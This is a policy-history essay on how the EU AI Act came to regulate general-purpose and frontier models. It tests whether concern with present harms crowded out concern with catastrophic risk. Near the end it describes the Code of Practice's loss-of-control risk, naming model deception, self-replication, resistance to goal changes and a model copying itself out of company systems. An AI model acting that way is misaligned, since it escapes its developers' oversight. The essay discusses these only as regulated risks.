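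The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) was the first plan for such a law, and it already focused on uses of AI. It proposed new obligations for high-risk applications only. Inside Privacy's *European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* explains that an application normally had to meet two conditions to count as high-risk. It had to belong to a sector where serious risks were likely, such as healthcare or transport, and its intended use had to be risky too. A program that books hospital appointments would meet the first condition but probably not the second. A few uses would be high-risk in any sector, and cep's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* gives recruitment as an example. The rules would therefore have covered an office-furniture company that bought software to choose its staff, even though office furniture is not a dangerous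 sector.

The exception shows that concern about discrimination influenced the text, but rights had a smaller place elsewhere in the White Paper. Smuha and Yeung say that the Commission largely overlooked the group's advice on protecting fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law, and ignored the precautionary approach altogether. Two of the group's ethicists, Mark Coeckelbergh and Metzinger, also argued in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. They thought the White Paper's best proposal was to assess systems before they reached the market, but objected that it covered only high-risk sectors. So at least two people who cared about both rights and long-term risks supported the step that later tied the Act to product law.

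### How product-safety law works

The EU has long regulated goods by their intended use. For example, a company that makes a home blood-pressure monitor for adults first states that purpose. It then finds out which legal requirements apply to a device with that purpose, tests the device against them and writes up the results. An outside body has to check the work for riskier products, while manufacturers assess many other products themselves. The company then declares that the product conforms, puts the CE mark on it and sells it anywhere in the Union. Public authorities can inspect products on sale and order unsafe ones removed.

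Under this system, manufacturers use a product's stated purpose to decide what to test for, and courts and inspectors use it to determine what the manufacturer promised. If a hospital uses the home monitor during surgery, the manufacturer can point to the instructions. This arrangement is sensible for products that do one or two things. Toys, radio equipment, measuring instruments and fertilisers all go through some version of it.

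The Commission's proposal of April 2021 applied the procedure to software. It replaced the White Paper's two classes with the four levels of risk used in the final Act, from banned practices down to systems with no new duties. Most of the text dealt with high-risk systems, and whether a system counted as high-risk depended on its intended purpose.

A firm selling a program for marking school exams would have to meet the high-risk requirements, because education is on the list of sensitive areas. It would assess its own compliance, declare that the program conforms and then sell it, much as the manufacturer of the monitor does. A pupil who got the wrong mark would have no part in this process. As Smuha and Yeung point out, the proposal gave no rights to the people on whom companies and governments used AI.

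The first step is to state a purpose, and the other steps depend on it. A general-purpose model has no particular purpose, so its developer has trouble with that step.

### The Commission's own reasons

The Commission was open about taking the idea from product safety law. Management Solutions (2021), a consultancy, summarised the proposal as classifying AI systems by intended purpose, "in line with existing product safety" legislation. The first recital, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206* (2021), gives the law's purpose as "to improve the functioning of the internal market". The next sentence lists health, safety and fundamental rights as public interests that the law also pursues, along with the free movement of AI products across borders.

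This order also had a legal reason. The EU can pass laws only where its treaties allow it, and Gstrein and colleagues identify the Act's main basis as the treaty article on harmonising the single market, with a further article on protecting personal data. A law passed on that main basis has to address obstacles to trade. If France and Poland each wrote their own rules for hiring software, a company would need two versions of its product, and the EU could step in. The European Parliament's summary of the proposal accordingly lists preventing market fragmentation among the aims, along with respect for fundamental rights and legal certainty for investors.

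The European Commission's impact assessment, which accompanied the proposal, described the task as "to address problems posed by the introduction and use of AI". This wording implies that problems begin when somebody puts a system to work. It suits concerns about discrimination and about product safety, such as the safety of lifts, equally well, but it would be a strange way to describe the risk that a model might escape its developer's control during testing.

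### What the product template explains

The parts of the proposal that cause the most trouble with frontier models come from product law. Because the proposal followed product law, the developer's stated purpose decided which rules applied, most duties fell on providers, and providers had to assess their systems before selling them. For the same reason, the proposal regulated placing systems on the market and using them, which leaves it unclear whether the rules would cover models that a developer keeps in-house.

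Product law does not explain why the Act lists border control, policing and employment as sensitive areas, because nothing in the law on toys or fertilisers would lead an official to choose them. It also does not explain the bans on practices such as social scoring. Product law can forbid an unsafe product, but the objection to a government's scoring system would be the same even if the system were accurate, secure and well documented.

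### What concern about rights explains

Those parts came from the debate on rights, as did much of the content of the high-risk requirements. The expert group's guidelines listed seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and data governance, transparency, and non-discrimination, and the Commission used them as a model for the obligations in its White Paper. Concern about rights is probably also why the Commission proposed a law at all. In 2018 it had preferred voluntary guidelines, but public anxiety about technology companies helped make that position hard to maintain.

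But a law designed mainly to protect rights would have looked different. Kaminski notes in *Regulating the Risks of AI* that the GDPR combines risk regulation with individual rights, so a person can make demands directly of a company that holds their data. The 2021 proposal gave people no equivalent rights. It also did not require an assessment of effects on fundamental rights, although the expert group had suggested one two years earlier. The Parliament added remedies and these assessments to its 2023 version.

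Rights scholars have been among the harshest critics of the form the Commission chose. Smuha and Yeung say the Commission treated AI systems like stand-alone products, when they are often closer to infrastructure, with effects that depend on the institutions around them. For example, a program that scores welfare claims may pass every technical test and still do harm if officials don't read the appeals. Smuha and Yeung also object that the Act leaves critical decisions to providers without enough oversight. Gstrein and colleagues report similar criticism from civil society groups, who wanted more attention to the harm AI might do to individuals and communities.

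Kaminski goes further and criticizes the whole idea of treating harms from AI as "risks" for companies to manage. Regulation of this kind is usually designed to fix a technology's faults on the assumption that people will adopt it, when sometimes it would be better not to use it at all. It works best for harms that can be counted, such as errors, and less well for harms such as the humiliation of being wrongly accused of fraud. Technical standards can also hide political choices, such as how many false accusations are acceptable, and people who are harmed often get no compensation.

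Kolt, who worried about large-scale harms, made the same two complaints, about product safety and about risks that nobody can quantify. The harm to a person wrongly accused of fraud and the chance of an AI catastrophe are both hard to put into a conformity assessment. If rights advocates had designed the Act to suit themselves, their leading scholars would have less reason to share Kolt's complaints.

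This does not rule out the focus on present harms as a partial cause. A law that protected fundamental rights better would still have been written around uses of AI. Violations of rights usually come from particular uses, such as refusing someone a loan or keeping them under surveillance, and the critics mainly demanded more uses on the lists, stricter bans and a way for victims to complain. None of these demands would have required a developer to test whether a model could attack a power grid. Both product law and concern about rights favored rules on uses, so the absence of rules on models cannot be attributed to either one alone.

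If hardly anyone in Brussels had worried about discrimination or surveillance, the Commission might have kept to voluntary guidelines, leaving no AI law to amend when general-purpose models became popular. Or it might have written a law for AI in machinery and medical devices, based on each product's intended purpose. It is hard to see how less concern about rights would have led to rules on frontier models by 2021.

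### What the technology explains

The simplest explanation may be that most AI in use at the time did one job. Gstrein and colleagues explain that traditional machine learning required a new labelled dataset and a new model for every task, and even then the result could be fragile. One model that detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre did markedly worse on similar scans from another. When a model has only one use, it hardly matters whether the law regulates the model or the use, since an official who knows what the model is for already knows most of its dangers.

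Few general-purpose models were on sale when officials were drafting the Act, and the documents reflect this. The expert group wrote in its 2018 draft that "all current AI is still domain-specific". The opening paragraph of the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the 2021 proposal gives the benefits of AI as "improving prediction, optimising operations and resource allocation, and personalising service delivery". This describes software that forecasts demand or recommends films well, but it leaves out writing an essay or a computer program on request, which made ChatGPT famous a year and a half later.

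Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, gives much the same account of the Commission's reasoning. Uuk thinks that reasoning failed once one model could support thousands of applications, because no single application showed the whole risk. Uuk helped shape the later rules on general-purpose models and so has an interest in the matter, but the proposal's text supports this account of the Commission's reasoning.

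The state of the technology in 2021 best explains why the Commission's proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. It explains less about the rest of the design. The Commission also decided against requiring independent inspectors for every high-risk product and against giving pupils and job applicants a right to complain. A law for single-purpose systems could have included either measure, and the decision to leave them out had nothing to do with what models could do at the time.

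It also can't fully excuse the lack of any provision for more general systems. The Parliament's summary describes the proposal's definition of AI as "future-proof", so the drafters were at least trying to look ahead, and the Commission's experts had told it in 2018 to pay attention to rare and extreme events. By August 2021, four months after the proposal, the Future of Life Institute and others were warning in the public consultation that the proposal didn't deal with general-purpose AI.

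## Who kept general-purpose models out of the Act, and who brought them in?

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) contains that August warning. The institute expected future systems to be even more general than GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before. It wanted providers to assess all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses, because a short list of stated purposes would miss many of them. It cited a present harm as evidence, GPT-3's tendency to link Muslims with shootings and bombs. It also wanted people affected by AI decisions to have a right to take legal action. So the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter began its campaign for rules on models by raising religious bias and access to the courts.

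The negotiations that followed are a good test of the displacement version of the crowding-out claim. If concern about present harms took effort away from frontier models, we would expect campaigners on those harms to have opposed rules on general-purpose models, or at least to have asked negotiators to deal with other issues first.

Both the Council and the Parliament had to agree on the Act. Governments take six-month turns holding the Council's presidency, and the one holding it writes the compromise texts.

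### The Council's first attempts

At first the Commission did not think the Act even needed to define general-purpose AI, "as only high-risk use is regulated", according to Council minutes obtained by Schyns (2023) for *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*. Schyns wrote the report for Corporate Europe Observatory, a research and campaign group that tries to expose and challenge corporate influence on EU policy. The group has a side in the argument, but many of its documents come from freedom-of-information requests and are useful whether or not one accepts its conclusions.

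Slovenia held the presidency in November 2021 and added the first article on general-purpose systems. Shrishak and Uuk (2022) complained in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* that the new text still failed to address the harms these systems cause. Kris Shrishak worked for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, so a civil-liberties group was already making the same complaint as Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute.

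France took over in 2022 and went further. Its proposal would have required providers of general-purpose systems to assess their own compliance with a lighter set of requirements than the one for high-risk systems. According to minutes from that May, some governments welcomed the idea, while others said the Act should not cover general-purpose AI at all.

In *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), the Future of Life Institute asked for an outside body, rather than the provider, to check each general-purpose system before sale. The provider would then attach the CE mark. Providers would also have to assess foreseeable misuse and keep looking for new risks after release. The main argument was that one flaw in a general-purpose system can spread to everything built on it. An anti-Muslim bias, for example, could turn up in news articles, teaching materials and chatbots, and the small companies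 selling those products might discover it only by accident. The paper does not mention extinction or loss of control.

That choice of examples was probably tactical, since officials in 2022 were more likely to act on bias than on runaway AI. If so, concern about present harms helped people who feared catastrophe. The paper also complicates the design version of the claim. The institute wanted to regulate the model and not just its uses, yet it borrowed the procedure from product law, including the CE mark and the idea of "reasonably foreseeable use".

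In October 2022, about five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, ten organisations wrote to members of the European Parliament. Most, including Access Now, European Digital Rights (EDRi) and the Polish foundation Panoptykon, worked on privacy and civil liberties. The Future of Life Institute and The Future Society, a think tank on AI governance, also signed. In *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022), they demanded that providers of general-purpose systems meet all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, however they made those systems available. They argued that a company adapting somebody else's model usually cannot see how the developer designed it and has little power to change how it behaves. They therefore wanted the company to be responsible for human oversight of its own product, and the developer for the model.

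Rights groups took up general-purpose models later than the Future of Life Institute did. In 2021 more than a hundred of them asked mainly for stricter rules on high-risk uses and for more bans. In the months between, the Council was already working on general-purpose systems, and the main resistance there did not come from rights groups. This weakens one argument that a supporter of the crowding-out claim could make, that the focus on uses caused a delay.

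### What the companies asked for

Google argued that companies adapting a general-purpose model for a risky task, rather than its original developer, should do the compliance work. Marian Croak, a Google vice-president, said so in April 2022 at a conference sponsored by Google and attended by one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act. In a paper for the Commission that July, Google added that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that complying with some of the requirements would be difficult or impossible.

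Microsoft told the Czech presidency later in the year that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI. It argued that nobody can meet the high-risk requirements for a tool without knowing its purpose. Legal scholars raised the same difficulty about the Act's categories, but they treated it as a fault in the law, while Microsoft used it as a reason to leave the tool out. The American government made a similar argument in a paper to the Czechs, warning that such requirements could be very burdensome and sometimes impossible to meet.

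BSA, a software trade association that Microsoft helped create, organised a letter against the proposals and said they would hurt both large and small developers. The secretary general of the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, advised members not to sign, according to Schyns. If the Act exempted Google and Microsoft, the duties would fall on the small companies that used their models.

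The Council adopted its text in December 2022. Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk* describes the Czech version as a step beyond the French one, because general-purpose systems that counted as high-risk would have to meet all the high-risk obligations. But the Council had the Commission adapt the requirements to these systems after a consultation and an impact assessment, which postponed any real duties by at least a year and a half. Providers could also avoid the obligations by ruling out high-risk uses in their instructions, the loophole Kolt criticized.

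Governments had therefore agreed in principle to regulate general-purpose AI before ChatGPT influenced the text, but they had agreed on little else.

### The Parliament after ChatGPT

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, told NBC Washington in *Europe Should Make Its A.I. Regulations More Sweeping, Prominent Experts Urge* that the attention to ChatGPT gave the exemption "greater visibility", but that many other kinds of AI without a fixed purpose would have benefited from it anyway.

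The Parliament's political groups had already taken positions in their amendments of 2022.

| Political group | Proposal for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|
| Greens; the Left | Treat a system as high-risk if its uses are undetermined |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | A limited assessment covering risk management, data, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Renew (liberal) | Rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity only |
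| European Conservatives and Reformists | No duties merely because a system is general-purpose |

The Greens and the Left wanted the strictest rules and were also closest to the rights groups. Schyns found that these two small groups reported nearly half of all the Parliament's meetings on AI with civil society organisations, but only 13 per cent of those with industry. If attention to rights had crowded out attention to models, one would expect the members who spent the most time on discrimination and surveillance to have had the least to say about general-purpose systems.

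In March 2023 the two members in charge of the Parliament's text, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed that systems able to write complex texts without human oversight should count as high-risk. Axel Voss of the European People's Party objected that this would cover many harmless activities. By June the Parliament had settled on a narrower rule, a new Article 28b for "foundation models", Stanford University's term for models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Providers would have to show how they dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, but their models would not automatically count as high-risk.

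Sarah Chander of EDRi, the best-known digital-rights network in Brussels, complained that the new rules on models covered far less than the Parliament's earlier work on general-purpose systems.

### The AI Now brief

The most direct evidence of where present-harm advocates stood is *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, published in April 2023, a few weeks after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. In it, Timnit Gebru, Alex Hanna, Amba Kak and colleagues asked the EU not to exempt developers of general-purpose models. Gebru and Hanna worked at DAIR, whose reply to the pause letter had urged regulators to concentrate on present practices. Kak was executive director of the AI Now Institute.

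They argued that some risks are part of the model and "cannot be effectively mitigated at the application layer". For example, a language model may have memorized someone's telephone number or medical documents, and a company that builds a poetry app on the model cannot remove them. They therefore wanted regulation to begin with the choice of training data and continue through testing and release. They also wanted to close the Council's loophole, because a line in the instructions forbidding risky uses would be as ineffective as privacy notices, which hardly anyone reads, and would leave small firms responsible for choices that only the developer could make.

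People who disagreed about whether to pause AI agreed that the Act should cover general-purpose models. Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* has 57 institutional and individual signatories. They include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had just answered the pause letter with a reply about "sci-fi worries", and two leaders of AlgorithmWatch, which later complained about the money going to long-term AI safety. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety also signed, as did Markus Anderljung, lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Häggström, who has criticized Gebru's treatment of the safety community.

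Their reasons differed, and the brief reflects its drafters' concerns. It describes the harms of hate speech, bias and loss of privacy, but not those of weapons or loss of control. The drafters also wanted a broad definition covering translation software, face recognition and statistical models for predicting illness, and warned against a law fitted too closely to chatbots.

Here the two concerns lead to slightly different priorities. Someone worried about pathogens would prefer an inspector to spend a month on the five most capable models, and might not mind if the law exempted translation software. By the brief's reasoning, that exemption would be a large hole in the law. The brief also criticized narrow benchmarks, with good reason in the case of bias, which differs between countries and groups. But a test of whether a model can help an amateur make a virus is necessarily narrow. These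 differences could have split the alliance if negotiators had offered rules on a few frontier models in exchange for dropping everything else. In the spring of 2023 nobody had made that offer, and the immediate choice was between some duties for developers and almost none.

The rights groups kept to this position. In July, Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, drafted with Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch, EDRi and others, called for "a clear set of obligations" on providers of general-purpose systems. The statement also made demands about how the Act classified high-risk uses.

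### How much lobbying was there?

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) gives the fullest figures on lobbying. Technology companies' spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million to €113 million a year between 2021 and 2023. Members of the Parliament reported 277 meetings about AI between January and mid-October 2023, of which 185 were with companies or trade associations and about one in ten was with a civil society organisation. Senior Commission officials reported 97 meetings: 84 with industry, twelve with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Google had ten meetings with commissioners or their staff, almost as many as all civil society groups combined.

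Lobbying in the Parliament peaked in March 2023, when Benifei and Tudorache made their proposal. Members registered 67 meetings, including four each with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The proposal then became weaker, and Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the lobbying worked.

These numbers show access more clearly than influence. The spending figures cover technology policy in general, not AI separately. Many members don't have to report their meetings, and one meeting may matter more than ten others. The March proposal might also have shrunk without any lobbying, because Benifei and Tudorache needed votes from parties whose amendments had been much milder all along.

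The companies' letters and the notes of their meetings are better evidence, because they show what the companies wanted. In March 2023 Microsoft told the Commission to regulate "the risk of the applications and not [...] the technology", an argument OpenAI had also made shortly before releasing ChatGPT. That September Google asked for rules only on the most capable foundation models, and only when someone deployed them for high-risk uses. Microsoft wanted to delete references to independent experts and to exempt foundation models that were not on the market. None of these requests had much to do with bias or catastrophic risk, although independent experts could have looked for either.

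Corporate Europe Observatory argues that talk of existential risk gave companies access to politicians and drew attention away from existing harms. In the same report, it calls for stricter rules on foundation models and regrets the loss of external checks, so at least one group that makes the distraction argument also wanted the models regulated.

### The three governments' paper

From the summer of 2023, the Council, the Parliament and the Commission negotiated the final text in closed talks known as trilogues. By October they were discussing a tiered system in which every foundation model would face some requirements and the most powerful would face more, including outside testing and checks after release. TIME reported that the Commission had suggested a two-tier compromise because governments thought the Parliament's rules were too broad. Microsoft quickly responded by asking negotiators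 to regulate only the top tier. Google wanted them to reject that tier, and compared it to inspecting how a car is made instead of crash-testing it.

On 10 November the talks broke down because France, Germany and Italy refused to accept binding rules on foundation models. In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), the three governments wrote that the Act regulates the application of AI, and that the inherent risks lie there "rather than in the technology itself". They proposed that developers instead follow a code of conduct and publish "model cards", documents describing a model's abilities, its limits, and the results of bias studies and security tests. No penalties would apply at first. If developers repeatedly broke the code without correcting the problem, the EU could consider penalties after a period of observation and an impact assessment.

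This is the argument for use-based regulation. In 2021 it had justified strict duties on companies that sold software for sorting job applicants, but in 2023 the three governments used it to spare the companies whose models such software might run on. DOT Europe and five other trade associations made the same argument on 27 November, complaining that rules for foundation models did not fit the Act's "technology neutral risk-based approach".

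This partly supports the design version of the crowding-out claim. Because the Commission had written the Act around uses, opponents of model rules could say they were defending the original plan, while supporters had to justify an exception. But governments and companies were the ones relying on the use-based argument. Rights groups had stopped accepting it for general-purpose models more than a year earlier.

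The argument also seems not to have been the main motive. France proposed duties for general-purpose systems when it held the presidency in 2022, although the Act was just as much about uses then. By November 2023 France had Mistral, a start-up that had raised €105 million within four weeks of its launch. Cédric O, a former French minister and an adviser to Mistral, was saying publicly that the Parliament's rules would effectively prohibit European language models. Germany had Aleph Alpha, which had recently raised about $500 million. The 2022 proposal may not have been what France itself wanted, because a government holding the presidency has to look for compromises. Still, national industry explains the change much better than any principle about where risk lies, and the three governments mention European competitiveness several times in their short paper.

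### Who defended the model rules?

In Amnesty International's *EU* (2023), Secretary General Agnès Callamard blamed the three governments for endangering the Act by opposing rules on foundation models. She did not ask the Parliament to give up those rules to save the bans and the rules on high-risk uses, as rights groups could have done. Amnesty had an obvious interest in a quick deal, because its main concerns were facial recognition, policing and migration. The whole Act was at risk, since European elections were due in 2024 and a new Parliament might not have wanted to finish it.

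AlgorithmWatch also opposed exempting generative AI, calling the wish to do so "highly irresponsible" in *Generative AI must be neither the stowaway nor the gravedigger* (2023). The Future of Life Institute agreed in *Protect the EU AI Act*, rejecting the claim that a law on products should not regulate models. On 28 November, a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that a law without foundation models would be a "historic failure", according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). The article's author, Jascha Bareis, wanted strict rules because security gaps and discriminatory biases in a foundation model can both spread into other products.

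Negotiators had little time that autumn, but the dispute over models used most of it. The Disruptive Competition Project, an industry blog, complained in *AI Act Negotiators Shouldn't Forget Critical Provisions, As Foundation Models Overshadow Debate* that recent talks had dealt almost exclusively with foundation models, leaving the bans and the list of high-risk uses unfinished. The blog had its own reasons to want more discussion, because it feared that the bans would catch useful services. But the order of events in the final session supports its complaint. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* that negotiators reached provisional terms on general-purpose AI early on a Thursday morning in December, and that police use of AI then held up the talks.

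Negotiators settled frontier models first and were exhausted by the time they settled facial recognition. If one subject crowded out another, the talks on models took time from the talks on rights. No one can tell whether another week would have produced stronger limits on the police, because many governments wanted wide exemptions and were unlikely to compromise. EDRi acknowledged a few gains for human rights in the deal but called it "mostly a shell" of the law Europe needed.

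The compromise that December kept two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model had basic duties, mostly about documentation and copyright, and providers of models with systemic risk had further ones. France, Germany and Italy had failed to keep binding duties out of the Act, but much of the detail moved to a code of practice, which was closer to what they had asked for.

### Mazzini's account

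Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* (2025) quotes an interview that Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's principal drafter at the Commission, gave to the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung. Mazzini says the Council was a week from finishing its text when ChatGPT appeared. He remembers the last year of negotiations as a panic, with "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios". The pause letter came out in March, and in September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke to the Parliament about the risk of extinction from AI. With elections approaching, Mazzini recalls, everyone wanted to pass a law quickly. On this account, legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models to a nearly finished law instead of starting a separate process, and never adapted the older categories to it.

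Silicon Continent is a blog that wants the EU to loosen its technology rules, and Mazzini now doubts whether the law should regulate AI as a technology at all. Neither is complaining that the Act neglects catastrophe, which makes the account more useful here, because it describes fear of catastrophe as one of the forces that pushed the models into the Act. It also suggests that without a law on uses, legislators would have had no nearly finished text to attach the chapter on models to, and a separate law on models would have had to start from nothing, with less than two years before the elections. This resembles the case of the invented agency in which frontier rules could pass only as part of a wider law.

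The account leaves out the year the Council had spent on general-purpose systems before ChatGPT appeared. Uuk argues that the chatbot only made a known problem "politically impossible to ignore". Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, also put the legislators' discovery of the gap too late, at ChatGPT's release.

But Boine and Rolnick agree with Mazzini that foundation models fit poorly into the Act, and they explain why better. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, four months after the Commission's White Paper and ten months before its proposal. The Commission could have reacted, but it kept its existing plan. They call this path dependence, meaning that earlier decisions limit later ones. This is the most plausible form of the crowding-out claim in this history. The categories chosen in 2020 made rules on models harder to write in 2023, even though the people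 who cared most about present harms were by then asking for such rules.

### The Code of Practice

The Act did not specify exactly which risks providers of the most capable models would have to assess. Nearly a thousand participants helped draft the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, and this time present harms and catastrophic risks did compete for space in it.

The first draft, from November 2024, included large-scale discrimination in its main list of systemic risks, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and manipulation. The third draft, from March 2025, moved discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights to a second list, which providers only had to consider. Rights groups and members of the Parliament, some of whom had negotiated the Act, protested. They objected that the drafters were using a voluntary code to narrow a law the Parliament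 had already passed. The final Code kept the shorter list of risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider risks to fundamental rights, but may conclude that their models pose none on a systemic scale.

Both sides could find support in the Act. Systemic risk has to be specific to the most capable models, which suggests that discrimination doesn't count, since a small, cheap model can discriminate as easily as a large one. But Recital 110 includes discrimination among its examples of systemic risk.

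The catastrophic risks stayed on the required list and the rights risks came off it, which is the opposite of what the crowding-out claim predicts. That does not prove that the catastrophic risks pushed out the rights risks. Companies had a reason to want a short list whatever was on it, because every compulsory entry means more testing. Deleting discrimination also added no tests for dangerous capabilities. The drafters could also expect the Act's rules on uses to deal with some of the discrimination, such as biased hiring software, but those rules do nothing about a general-purpose model that can help someone make a pathogen.

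## Which EU rules took effect first, and who enforces them?

The neglect version of the crowding-out claim is about what the rules cover, so it can be tested against the AI Act as it stood in late 2026, especially the chapter on general-purpose models and the Code of Practice.

### What developers of frontier models must do

A developer must first work out whether its model poses systemic risk, which is presumed if training took more than 10^25 operations. A common rule of thumb estimates six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of one) of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore need about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. With half the text, it would fall below. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the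 threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is equally capable.

Article 55 then imposes four duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do something dangerous. It must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and it must protect the model and the computers that hold it from attackers.

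The article is short, and most of the practical detail is in the Code's chapter on safety and security. Suppose a company thinks its new model may be good at cyberattacks, one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. The company describes how an attack could happen and decides in advance how much risk it would accept. It tests the model, usually with outside evaluators as well as its own staff, and leaves a margin for error because tests can miss things. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again, or not go ahead. It also writes a report on this process for the AI Office.

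Loss of control is on the same list of four risks. The Code defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed among the possible sources. These are much the same worries that Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed from the arguments about existential risk.

The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. A company has two days if its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of the company's systems. It has ten days after a death, and fifteen after serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights. Companies therefore report present and catastrophic harms through the same channel, with more time for some present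 harms.

Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that refuses still has the duties in Article 55 and must show some other way of meeting them. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025) counted 27 signatories by mid-September that year.

The neglect version is therefore wrong about what the EU's rules cover. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says that the rules cover "AI acting outside human control". According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Act sets the same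 maximum, €15 million or 3 per cent, for most breaches of the high-risk rules.

### The order of the dates

EU legislators also made the duties on frontier models apply before most of the rules on sensitive uses. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened the gap by postponing the high-risk requirements but not the duties for general-purpose models.

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
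|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| AI Office's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Disclosure duties for chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | mostly unchanged |
| High-risk uses on the list, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
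| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Article 113 of the original Act sets the date for general-purpose models, and the amendment did not change that line. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026), another law firm's summary, confirms that the amendment does not suspend or defer these duties. They had little force in the first year because the Commission could not investigate providers, order corrections or impose fines until August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

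In December 2026, a company releasing a frontier model already has to test it for dangerous abilities, but a company selling software that ranks job applicants does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. A hiring program that goes on sale before December 2027 will have to meet them only once the provider significantly changes its design, although systems that public authorities use must comply by August 2030.

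Nobody could enforce the Act's high-risk rules in 2026. These rules are the main part of the Act that deals with bias in hiring, lending and education, and supposedly the part that took up regulators' effort. This timing counts against the crowding-out claim, because inspections of hiring software under those rules cannot be why officials had too little time for frontier models.

Among the other rules on present harms, the original bans took effect six months before the duties on general-purpose models, and the disclosure rules for chatbots took effect on the same day as the AI Office's new powers. The amendment also added a ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. So officials do now spend time on some rules on present harms, although these rules are much narrower than the high-risk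 chapter.

The Parliament adopted its position on the postponement by 569 votes to 45, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. In the recitals to the amendment, EU legislators blamed the postponement on late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Without standards, a firm that wants to comply has to guess what a legal phrase such as "appropriate" accuracy means for its product. A government that had put its best people into protecting job applicants would probably have had an authority ready on time. In many cases, the rules on present harms were short of the resources they had supposedly consumed.

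### Counting effort instead of dates

A supporter of the claim can reply that dates are the wrong measure, because officials start work on a rule years before it applies. This is the better argument, and some of the numbers support it.

The chapter on high-risk systems has 44 articles (Articles 6 to 49). The chapter on general-purpose models has six, and another seven elsewhere cover how the Commission supervises those models. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies for technical standards for high-risk systems on ten subjects, including risk management and human oversight. General-purpose models have the Code instead of these standards.

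The numbers of authorities are just as uneven. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a note for the European Parliament's research service, describes a hybrid system in which the member states and the Commission share enforcement. Each of the 27 states must name at least one authority to police AI systems on the market and at least one to approve the bodies that certify them, for a total of at least 54 appointments. Only the Commission supervises general-purpose models, through the AI Office.

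Still, these counts exaggerate the difference in effort. Twelve of the 44 high-risk articles cover only certification bodies, which most providers of listed uses will never deal with because they assess their own systems. Article 55 is a single article, but one of its duties, evaluating a frontier model, can occupy a team of specialists for months. The high-risk rules apply to far more companies, since any small firm that sells an exam-marking program may be a provider of a high-risk system, while only a few companies train models above the threshold.

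More importantly, most of the effort on high-risk uses could not have gone to frontier models. Portugal pays the labour inspector in Lisbon who will one day check hiring software. Without that inspector, the AI Office would not have an extra person to test models for hacking skills. In the example of the agency with 100 posts, these are posts that another government created for another purpose.

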